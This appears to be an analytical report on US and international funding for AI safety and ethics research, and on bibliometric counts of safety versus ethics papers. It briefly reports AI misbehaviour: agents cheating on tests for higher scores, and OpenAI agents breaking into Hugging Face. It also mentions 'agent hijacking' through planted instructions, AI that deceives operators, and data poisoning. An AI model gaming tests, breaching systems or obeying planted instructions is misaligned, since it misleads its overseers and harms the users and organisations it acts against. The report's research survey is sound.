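The amount an agency commits to spend in a year can also differ widely from the amount Congress provides for that year. NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38 million. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, mostly because it could use the money left over. Its AI budget grew by 10 per cent between the two years, while it expected its commitments to grow by 83 per cent. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just CAISI.

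Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap is probably wider, because at $1.30 to the pound, the £60 million planned for the British institute in 2026/27 is worth $78 million, nearly eight times CAISI's $10 million. The lower ratio could come from comparing pounds with dollars without converting them.

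### Request, authorisation and appropriation

Reports on CAISI's future budget use three kinds of figure. The president's request is a proposal to Congress. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme and often states how much Congress may give it. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. Congress can appropriate much less than it has authorised, and it often ignores the request.

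A budget request can differ from the amount Congress agrees to by billions of dollars, so it can be a misleading estimate of federal research spending. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 per cent in 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Congress instead settled on $8.8 billion, a little below the previous year's $9.1 billion.

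The table lists the main figures for CAISI.

| Document | Amount for CAISI | What the document does |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's instructions for 2026 spending | Up to $10 million | Directs money that Congress has appropriated |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Proposes a budget |
| House appropriators' report for 2027 | Up to $15 million | Proposes an appropriation |
| H.R. 9363, as a House committee approved it in June 2026 | $20 million a year | Would authorise funding |
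| House legislation described by Vedomosti in November 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Would authorise funding |

NIST has published two totals for the 2027 request. In its budget submission, it asks for $27 million, which is the existing $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. The extra $1 million is almost certainly an inflation adjustment for the whole AI budget, which would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. Only $16 million of that rise is for expanding CAISI.

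Pay and benefits for new staff would take about a third of the $16 million. CAISI would gain 34 posts, but NIST expected them to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in 2027 because some would be vacant for part of the year. The best-paid posts pay about $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies, so CAISI may have more trouble filling the posts than funding them. Grants would rise by only $0.8 million, so very little of the increase would reach university researchers.

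The administration wanted to expand CAISI rapidly while cutting most of NIST's other research. It asked for $729 million for the agency's laboratory programmes, 14 per cent less than in 2026. Funding for quantum technology would fall from $90 million to $62 million, and funding for biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million.

House appropriators proposed less for CAISI but about the same total for the laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Report* (2026) provides up to $15 million for CAISI. Less than that would be left for CAISI's own tests, since the money must also pay for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify a chip's location. Verifying location could help the United States enforce its export controls on China and help countries check that others were keeping an agreement to limit dangerous AI.

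Congress had not settled the 2027 appropriation by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had prepared a draft bill, dated 12 November, but had not yet debated it. The committee's Republican majority proposed $1.1 billion for NIST in its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no separate figure for CAISI. The government was running on a stopgap law that was due to expire on 11 December, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI was probably still operating on about $10 million a year.

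### The proposed $100 million

The figure of $100 million a year comes from a proposed amendment to H.R. 9363, a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The version that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

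Support for a larger budget grew the following month, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte told Kratsios that the incident showed how urgent CAISI's work was. He repeated his estimate that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year.

In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that this amount was in the legislation itself. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a House text that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The text may be a revised bill or the broad AI package that Obernolte published as a draft in June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package was later split into 11 bills, and that Obernolte thought they could be recombined for a vote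 in December.

The draft's passage looks uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the draft with Obernolte, was reworking its safety rules and might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers in January, so she has less reason to compromise with him. Even if Congress authorized the $100 million, CAISI would not receive the money until Congress also appropriated it.

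### What CAISI does

CAISI's stated aims are mainly economic and strategic. NIST (2026) lists five: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. None mentions human extinction, loss of control over AI, or discrimination.

Much of CAISI's testing is still relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI checks whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. It has also studied how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cheat on tests to get higher scores. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI study the same behaviour, because a system that can cheat on a test might also hide a dangerous ability.

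Other CAISI work fits the catastrophic-risk agenda less well. CAISI measures how good models are at software engineering and mathematics, which interests businesses as much as safety researchers. It has examined whether models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeat the Communist Party's views. It also studies "agent hijacking", in which someone plants instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. Like other cybersecurity work, this could count towards either agenda.

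The requested $16 million divides in a similar way. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to assess their performance, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". Counting only the $11 million as catastrophic-risk spending would still include ordinary tests of how well the systems perform.

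CAISI's budget also leaves out relevant work elsewhere in government. CAISI leads a task force on AI and national security whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, but the time their staff spend on it does not appear in CAISI's budget. House appropriators also proposed up to $6 million for NIST to develop standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. That is 40 per cent of what they proposed for CAISI, but a search for "AI safety" would miss it.

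Part of the roughly $45 million that NIST has for AI outside CAISI funds work on present harms. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. One of its projects helps organisations assess the effects of AI systems in use, and another is developing a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes in court evidence. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. A smaller share of the $45 million may now go to research on discrimination, even if the total stays the same.

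The size of CAISI's budget also doesn't show how much influence it has. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a marginal part in the government's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, although it seems to have tested one of them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST had told Congress that the larger budget would raise the number of published reports from four to eight in 2027, which can't happen if the ban continues.

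Groups from both agendas want CAISI and NIST to have more money. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to House appropriators asking them to increase both budgets. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned with catastrophic risk; Public Knowledge, which campaigns for consumers and an open internet; and companies that sell AI products. Such different groups could agree partly because they asked for "testing, security, and evaluation" without saying which dangers NIST should test for.

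### The National Science Foundation's programmes

University research on AI depends much more on NSF than on NIST. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports that in 2024 NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer science and the second largest in social science and psychology. Most of this money goes through general programmes, where a project on biased hiring software may compete with one on faster databases. But NSF has also run two programmes that correspond roughly to the agendas on present harms and catastrophic risk.

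The National Science Foundation (NSF) began its Fairness in AI program in 2019 as a partnership with Amazon. NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for university research on bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems. In 2023, NSF began Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program that included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. It funded research on keeping machine-learning systems safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen.

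The fairness and safety programmes were each worth $20 million, but NSF's own share was up to $10 million for fairness and $15 million for safety. The safety programme used a broad definition, so a project to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians in fog would fit it at least as well as one on AI that deceives its operators. NSF's larger share for safety therefore does not show that it preferred to fund work on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's totals also include the $5 million it gave to the safety programme.

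The worry that funders will influence the research they support applies to both co-funders. Amazon sells AI systems that fairness researchers might criticise, and Open Philanthropy had a view about which risks mattered most.

Both programmes were temporary. NSF held competitions for Fairness in AI from 2019 to 2021 and for the safety programme in 2023 and 2024. Researchers could still apply to NSF's general programmes afterwards, so federal support for these subjects may have continued, but it is harder to find without a named programme.

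NSF and NIST also fund an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. The institute received a $20 million award in 2023, as much as the whole Fairness in AI programme. Its researchers study how the people affected by AI can take part in designing and governing it. Most of the award therefore counts as funding for research on present harms.

### The grant terminations of 2025

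On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Over the following weeks, it terminated more than a thousand grants across many fields. AI fairness research was particularly vulnerable because its researchers often describe their work in terms of race, gender and unequal treatment.

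The loss to AI fairness research is hard to measure in dollars. Adding up the original value of the terminated grants would overstate it, since researchers had already spent part of the money. If NSF ended a three-year grant of $600,000 after two years of even spending, the researcher lost $200,000. The total would also count grants that were later restored. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

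The terminations may also have reduced research in ways that a list of cancelled grants would not show. A researcher might decide not to propose a study of racial bias in medical software, or might propose the same study as work on "accuracy across patient groups". A search of grant titles for "bias" or "fairness" would show the same fall in both cases, even though only the first reduces the amount of research.

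Larger cuts are possible. The president's 2027 request would give NSF $4.0 billion, less than half its 2026 budget, and would close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House bill provides $7.0 billion and neither supports nor rejects the closure, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for these subjects. The Senate draft provides $8.8 billion. Closing the directorate would hurt research on AI's social effects more than research on making models reliable, because computer scientists who work on reliability can apply to other parts of NSF.

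### Canada, the European Union and Japan

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute, or C$10 million a year on average. This was about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute's budget is easy to compare with CAISI's, but the institute covers AI safety broadly, so not all of the money is for catastrophic risk.

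In the European Union, research and regulation overlap. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and also promotes European AI, so counting its whole budget as safety research would include spending on lawyers, inspectors and industrial policy. Research grants come mainly from Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, which has calls for proposals on "trustworthy" AI. The Commission's expert group defined trustworthy AI in 2019 as lawful, ethical and robust, so a single grant could pay for work on both discrimination and technical failures.

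Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and several ministries take part. A fair comparison with Canada must include the staff and services that the agency and ministries provide, as well as any money labelled for the institute.

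## Georgetown's estimate that two per cent of AI research concerns safety

The most quoted count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety, and got the same figure a year later with newer data. The estimate covers some research on present harms and some on catastrophic risk, but can't show which area is smaller.

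### How ETO made the count

ETO and CSET maintain a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles from several databases. It includes journal articles, working papers and preprints, and a program removes duplicates. For its estimate, ETO used only articles with an English title or abstract, so it missed work published solely in Chinese. The estimate also excludes research that companies or armed forces kept private.

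According to ETO's *Documentation*, one program identifies AI articles and a second, the safety classifier, identifies which of those concern safety. To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, venues and dates, to label more articles automatically, and trained the classifier on the labels these rules produced.

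Even people disagreed about which articles counted as safety research. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels matched 75 per cent of the time. In ETO's tests, 73 per cent of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it found 80 per cent of all the safety articles. These errors partly cancel out in the total. If the same rates applied to 30,000 marked articles, about 22,000 would be safety research and the classifier would have missed about 5,500 others, so the true total would be about 27,500.

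The rates may not apply to AI research as a whole, because some of the articles ETO used to build and test the classifier came from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common. Safety papers are rare in the wider field, so even a low error rate can produce many false positives. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 per cent of 1.2 million AI articles, it would add 12,000 to the count. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives and calls all its totals estimates.

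### Three editions and a steady share

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. In 2026, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2019–2024. The announcement doesn't discuss safety, but the total number of safety articles can be estimated from the new country tables. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and puts them at 21 per cent of the world total, which gives about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles.

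| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (calculated) |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | Not calculated |
| Share of AI articles | About 2% | About 2% | About 3% (calculated) |
| Average citations, safety articles | 33 | 28 | Not calculated |
| Average citations, all AI articles | 16 | 16 | Not calculated |

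The rise to 3 per cent is smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 safety articles is 2.5 per cent of that. ETO also changed how it collected data between the second and third editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping one commercial database removed about 7 per cent of publications but had little effect on overall totals.

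The number of safety articles can grow by more than 300 per cent while their share of AI research stays steady, if the rest of AI research grows at the same rate. Suppose researchers publish 50,000 AI articles in one year, 1,000 of them on safety. If both numbers quadruple in five years, 4,000 of 200,000 articles will be on safety, which is still 2 per cent.

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole, which expanded by 121 per cent between 2017 and 2022. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives yearly counts that rise from about 1,800 safety articles to over 7,000, so safety's share of a single year's articles must have nearly doubled. If AI research as a whole grew by the same number of articles each year, that share rose from about 1.4 per cent to more than 2.5 per cent. The published 2 per cent doesn't reflect this rise because it is a rounded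 average over six years, and the first two editions share five of those years.

The world share also depends on which countries publish most. Semafor reported that safety made up 5 per cent of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021 but 1 per cent of Chinese ones. In the newest data the shares are about 4.5 and 1.5 per cent. China publishes more AI research than America and its output is growing faster, which holds down the world share even when safety's share is rising in both countries. The Chinese figure is particularly uncertain because the data are restricted to English.

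Researchers cite the average safety article more often than the average AI article, so the field does not seem to lack academic attention. But in the 2019–2024 data, the top-cited group makes up only 14 per cent of American safety articles and accounts for about two-thirds of their citations. The averages don't show whether those papers are about fairness, reliability or loss of control.

### What the definition includes

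ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are intended to do, with "minimal adverse side effects", when people use them in the real world. It assumes that nobody intends a system to do something a reasonable outsider would condemn. A lender's software that illegally discriminates by race is therefore malfunctioning, as is a self-driving car that kills someone, and research on preventing either failure counts as safety research.

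The definition also includes alignment, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and ways of explaining their decisions. In its first edition, ETO picked out notable groups of papers on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (tampering with a system's training data) and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. The work on fairness and gender bias is about present harms. The other three subjects can concern present harms or catastrophic risk, depending on the system and the danger.

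Yet ETO leaves out a good deal of research on present harms. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and usually excludes studies of whether companies produce their training data responsibly. It also would not normally count a philosopher's argument about what fairness means, although it would count a method for applying a particular definition.

The estimate also omits some work on catastrophic risk. It excludes research agendas and is less likely to include public policy papers. ETO also excludes work on indirect effects, giving the example of an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. It might exclude a paper on people gradually handing over control to AI, a danger that Bengio and colleagues describe, for the same reason.

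Sorting all 45,000 articles by agenda would therefore capture only part of the research on each. ETO's total also doesn't show how many of the articles are mainly about catastrophic risk. A quarter of them would be 0.5 per cent of AI research, and a twentieth would be 0.1 per cent. ETO warns readers who care mostly about longer-term dangers, or about one type of bias, that its figures may not match the research they have in mind.

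The list of companies with the most safety articles gives some idea of how different that body of research is. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and has reason to study whether software works reliably on the road, is in the top ten for 2019–2024 with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, though they may do far more safety research than they publish in a form that ETO can count.

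### The narrower count of 2022

CSET had published a narrower count before ETO wrote its definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covered only technical research on unintended behaviour by AI. Toner and Acharya searched for work on robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its goal should be. Their search terms did not include "fairness" or "bias".

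The Georgetown researchers searched groups of papers linked by citations. They found 42 groups in which at least 5 per cent of papers used a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They kept 13 groups after reading titles, then read samples of titles and abstracts and kept the eight in which at least 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant. Those eight contained 15,197 papers, or 0.8 per cent of the 1.9 million papers in all the groups that were mostly about AI.

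Not all of the 15,197 papers concerned safety. Applying Toner and Acharya's estimate of each group's relevance leaves about 12,500, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. But they expected to have missed many safety papers in groups on other subjects.

Even this count is a poor measure of work on catastrophic risk. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a stop sign with stickers that cause it to be read as a speed limit. Toner and Acharya also thought that much of the reward-learning research had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

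The group of papers most directly about catastrophe did not meet the Georgetown researchers' search criteria, so they described it in an appendix. It contained 1,268 papers on AI's risks and future, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but also work on public opinion and the philosophy of intelligence. The researchers judged about 41 per cent of the group relevant, or some 520 papers.

| What counts as safety research | Papers | Share of AI papers |
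|---|---|---|
| ETO's broad definition, 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 2% |
| Eight groups on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| One group on AI's risks and future | 1,268 | 0.07% |

The definition explains only part of the drop from 2 per cent to 0.8. Toner and Acharya used an older collection that included a large Chinese database, and they counted whole groups of papers, whereas ETO classified each article separately. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, noted that such groups "do not neatly correspond to specific topics". A different choice of papers can raise the share far above 2 per cent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5 per cent, as safety and reliability research.

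### How people use the figure

DailyAI followed its report of the 2 per cent figure with warnings about existential risk. A reader who thinks of AI safety mainly as existential risk could easily conclude that 2 per cent of AI research was about preventing human extinction, but some of the articles counted as safety research were about gender bias.

A wiki page called *Safety Research & Resources* lists a share of 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications among its "disparity metrics", next to a comparison involving existential risk. This placement gives the impression that someone has measured the share of research on catastrophic risk. The site has little authority, but the mistake is easy to make. A share of that size fits a broad count of safety research like ETO's, and the share for catastrophic risk alone would almost certainly be smaller. The figure therefore understates the neglect of catastrophic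 risk that it seems to show.

Bengio and colleagues' use of the same range is easier to defend, even though their paper is about extreme risks. They wrote that dealing with present and emerging risks is not an either/or choice, and their list of research problems includes both reducing bias and keeping control of AI. A broad count suited their argument because they were asking for more money for safety and ethical use together. A campaigner against algorithmic discrimination could cite the same figure with about as much justification.

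People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated can use ETO's data to argue that safety research is doing well. As Semafor describes this view, 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology, and one might ask how many papers on car safety appeared before the Model T went on sale. The comparison is weak because the early car industry did not produce a million papers on other subjects. But it does raise a reasonable doubt about using percentages to judge whether safety is neglected. A thousand more papers on recognising objects in photographs would lower safety's share without necessarily creating any new danger to study.

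## Counting safety and ethics papers at major conferences

Georgetown's estimate combines research on present harms with research on catastrophic risk. Other researchers have tried to separate safety from ethics by sorting the papers at the main AI conferences, where much of the field's peer-reviewed work appears. In one count, safety rose from almost none of the papers at three leading conferences in 2019 to a twelfth in 2026. The counts differ on whether safety or ethics is larger, mainly because they cover different conferences and define the two subjects differently.

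### Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

Much of the most prominent work on machine learning appears at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The total excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

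A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety (problems of misalignment and of the most advanced models); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. A study of why chatbots invent facts would normally count towards truthfulness, and a study of biased hiring software towards ethics.

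| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| Total | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but the number of safety papers rose 111-fold. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. Safety papers' share of accepted papers rose most between 2023 and 2024. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By then, they had powerful chatbots to test, and companies had a commercial reason to stop those chatbots from producing harmful text.

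*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* put safety at about 2 per cent of papers at top machine-learning conferences in 2023, close to the 1.5 per cent in this count for that year. The 2 per cent figure is now out of date, because the present share at these conferences is four times as high.

The researchers gave no error rate for the classifier in their summary. Its false-positive rate must have been very low in 2019, because wrongly marking 1 per cent of the other papers as safety research would have added 27 papers, three times as many as it found. The rate may be higher for recent years, because many ordinary papers on language models now mention alignment or safety. But a false-positive rate of 1 per cent in 2026 would account for only about 110 of the 999 papers, so most of the growth would remain.

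The safety class doesn't measure how much research addresses catastrophic risk. The researchers didn't score papers' relevance to human extinction because they found that language models were poor at judging it. The largest subfield in the class is interpretability, which can serve work on either present harms or catastrophic risk.

The summary also gives no total for the ethics-and-fairness class, although the researchers have released their data files. Without that total, the count shows that safety papers have increased quickly but not whether they now outnumber ethics papers.

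### Who produced the safety papers

The researchers then checked whether the safety papers showed an affiliation with, or thanked, any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve did. The share fell from 56 per cent in 2019 (five of nine papers) to 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 954).

The organisations and funders on the list were linked to thirty times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but papers without any link to them rose from four to 804. The 2019 percentage is unreliable, because one paper more or less would move it by 11 points. The 2026 percentage is probably a little low, because the researchers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations and would have counted any new safety group missing from their list as outside the field. Even so, most recent safety papers seem to come from people outside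 the dedicated field.

Philanthropic totals therefore miss most of the effort behind these papers. Universities, governments and companies presumably pay for it, as they do for much ethics research. McAleese estimated that funders outside effective altruism spend about $1 million on academic safety work in an ordinary year. That may have been a fair guess for 2023, when the three conferences together accepted 101 safety papers, but 804 papers in one year must have cost far more.

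Researchers outside the dedicated safety field may not share its concerns. A professor who studies how to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers may be thinking of racist abuse or of engineered epidemics, and readers often can't tell which from the abstract. Some of these researchers may have taken up the subject because safety organisations had made it respectable, but a paper's acknowledgements wouldn't show that influence.

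MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42, though the researchers say their method favoured Mila over the companies. If every paper with at least one affiliated author counts, the companies are ahead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

Authors acknowledged Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5 per cent of the safety papers and twelve times as many as for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety by 2023, or $2.8 million for each of those 120 papers. That is not a plausible cost per paper, because much of the money paid for work that conference proceedings don't record, such as training, policy work and research that appears on blogs. The count includes only nine papers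 on AI control, for example, although Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which specialises in it.

### Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller counted both safety and ethics papers among 102,329 papers from four machine-learning conferences, five language-processing venues and three specialised conferences. The specialised conferences are FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which focus on ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

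The search began with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords taken from surveys of each field. The safety list includes "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", but also broad terms such as "testing", "honesty" and "explainability". The ethics list includes "racial bias" and "predictive policing", but also "transparency" and "copyright". Nearly 12,000 papers matched at least one keyword.

In the appendix to an earlier version, Roytburg and Miller report testing the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. They also produced false matches, at rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller added another filter because of these rates, although the rates can't be that high across the whole collection, since only about 12 per cent of it matched any keyword.

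The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether each matching paper was mainly about safety or ethics. They instructed it to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another field, research on ordinary cybersecurity, and datasets or surveys that contribute nothing new to either subject. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions and agreed closely with the model.

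However, the model filtered out 47 per cent of the NeurIPS papers that had matched a keyword but only 2 per cent of the ICLR ones, although the two conferences publish similar research. Roytburg and Miller don't explain the difference. They ended up counting similar shares of each conference's papers, 6.7 per cent at NeurIPS and 5.7 per cent at ICLR, so the uneven filtering may have had little effect on the total.

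Papers were classified by the share of their keyword matches that were safety keywords. A share of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

This makes the label depend on an author's vocabulary. A paper that proposes a way to tell loan applicants why a bank's software turned them down counts as pure safety if its abstract contains "explainability" and no ethics keyword. A paper on gender bias becomes mixed if it mentions "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) once. The language model also assigned each paper to safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller based their final labels on the keywords.

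Ethics probably leads by more than these totals show, because the keywords missed a fifth of the ethics papers in the test and less than a tenth of the safety papers. Correcting both totals at those rates gives about 3,700 pure ethics papers and 3,170 pure safety papers. But the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the actual search may have missed a larger share of both than the test did.

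The number of papers on safety or ethics rose from 510 in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 total of 1,275 is incomplete because the collection lacks that year's ICML and NeurIPS papers. The combined total rose less than fourfold between 2020 and 2024, while the other study's count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose fourteenfold. Safety may therefore have grown faster than ethics, although the two studies define safety differently.

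### Collaboration between the two fields

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection were between people on the same side. Random pairing would give about 50 per cent, since the two sides are similar in size.

That figure seems to obscure a large middle group, the 51 per cent of these authors whose papers matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation used only two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with each other, as were 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers'. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, were within a group. The calculation must therefore have either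 left out collaborations involving the mixed authors or assigned them to one side.

Testing the complaint that safety draws talent away from ethics would require following individual authors from year to year. If very few people worked on both, most of the growth in safety would have come from people who had never worked on ethics. But half of the repeat authors fall between the two fields, so the data are consistent with considerable movement between them.

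Roytburg and Miller also conclude that links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect many others.

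### Why the counts disagree

The table compares four collections that researchers have used to study the two fields.

| Collection | Papers examined | Period | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 55,794 | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | No total in the summary |
| Silva | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | 2,959, plus 609 mixed |
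| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Two chosen samples | To July 2025 | 1,780 | 1,770 |

The near tie between safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's count depends on two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. These supplied only 1.4 per cent of the papers Roytburg and Miller collected but 1,349 of the 6,442 they kept. If all 1,349 were pure ethics papers, excluding them would reduce the ethics total to 1,610, compared with 2,874 for safety. The real gap would be smaller, since some of those papers are presumably mixed.

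There is a good case for including FAccT and AIES when measuring how much ethics research exists, because both conferences were founded to publish it. But these counts leave out blogs and preprint sites, where much of the newest safety work appears. Counts that include the two conferences therefore cover the ethics field's own outlets but miss the safety field's.

In Silva's data, ethics papers outnumber safety papers even at general conferences. Ethics conferences supplied 2.5 per cent of the 69,290 papers, or about 1,730. Even if all of these were among Silva's 4,226 ethics papers, the other 2,500 or so must have come from conferences on machine learning and language processing, and that is more than the total number of safety papers in the data.

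The different definitions probably explain much of this reversal. Silva defined safety narrowly, whereas Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords also cover explainability and a model's performance on unfamiliar data. Silva's definition of ethics may be broader than theirs, particularly on privacy. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "data privacy" but not "differential privacy", a common mathematical method for protecting the people in a dataset, so their search could easily have missed technical work on privacy.

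Counts that use similar definitions of safety give similar results. Safety made up 3.1 per cent of the papers in Silva's sample and 3.2 per cent of those at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS over the same six years. The conferences only partly overlap, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the narrower definition gives fairly stable results.

The choice of years matters more for safety than it would for a slow-growing field. More than 40 per cent of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2026, which the other collections don't cover. The lead that Silva found for ethics may already have shrunk or disappeared at the general conferences.

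Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later appear at a conference, so including them would count the same work twice. They also left out journals, which excludes work such as a law professor's article on police use of face recognition or a sociologist's study of warehouse workers. These omissions affect both fields, but the studies don't measure which field has more work left out.

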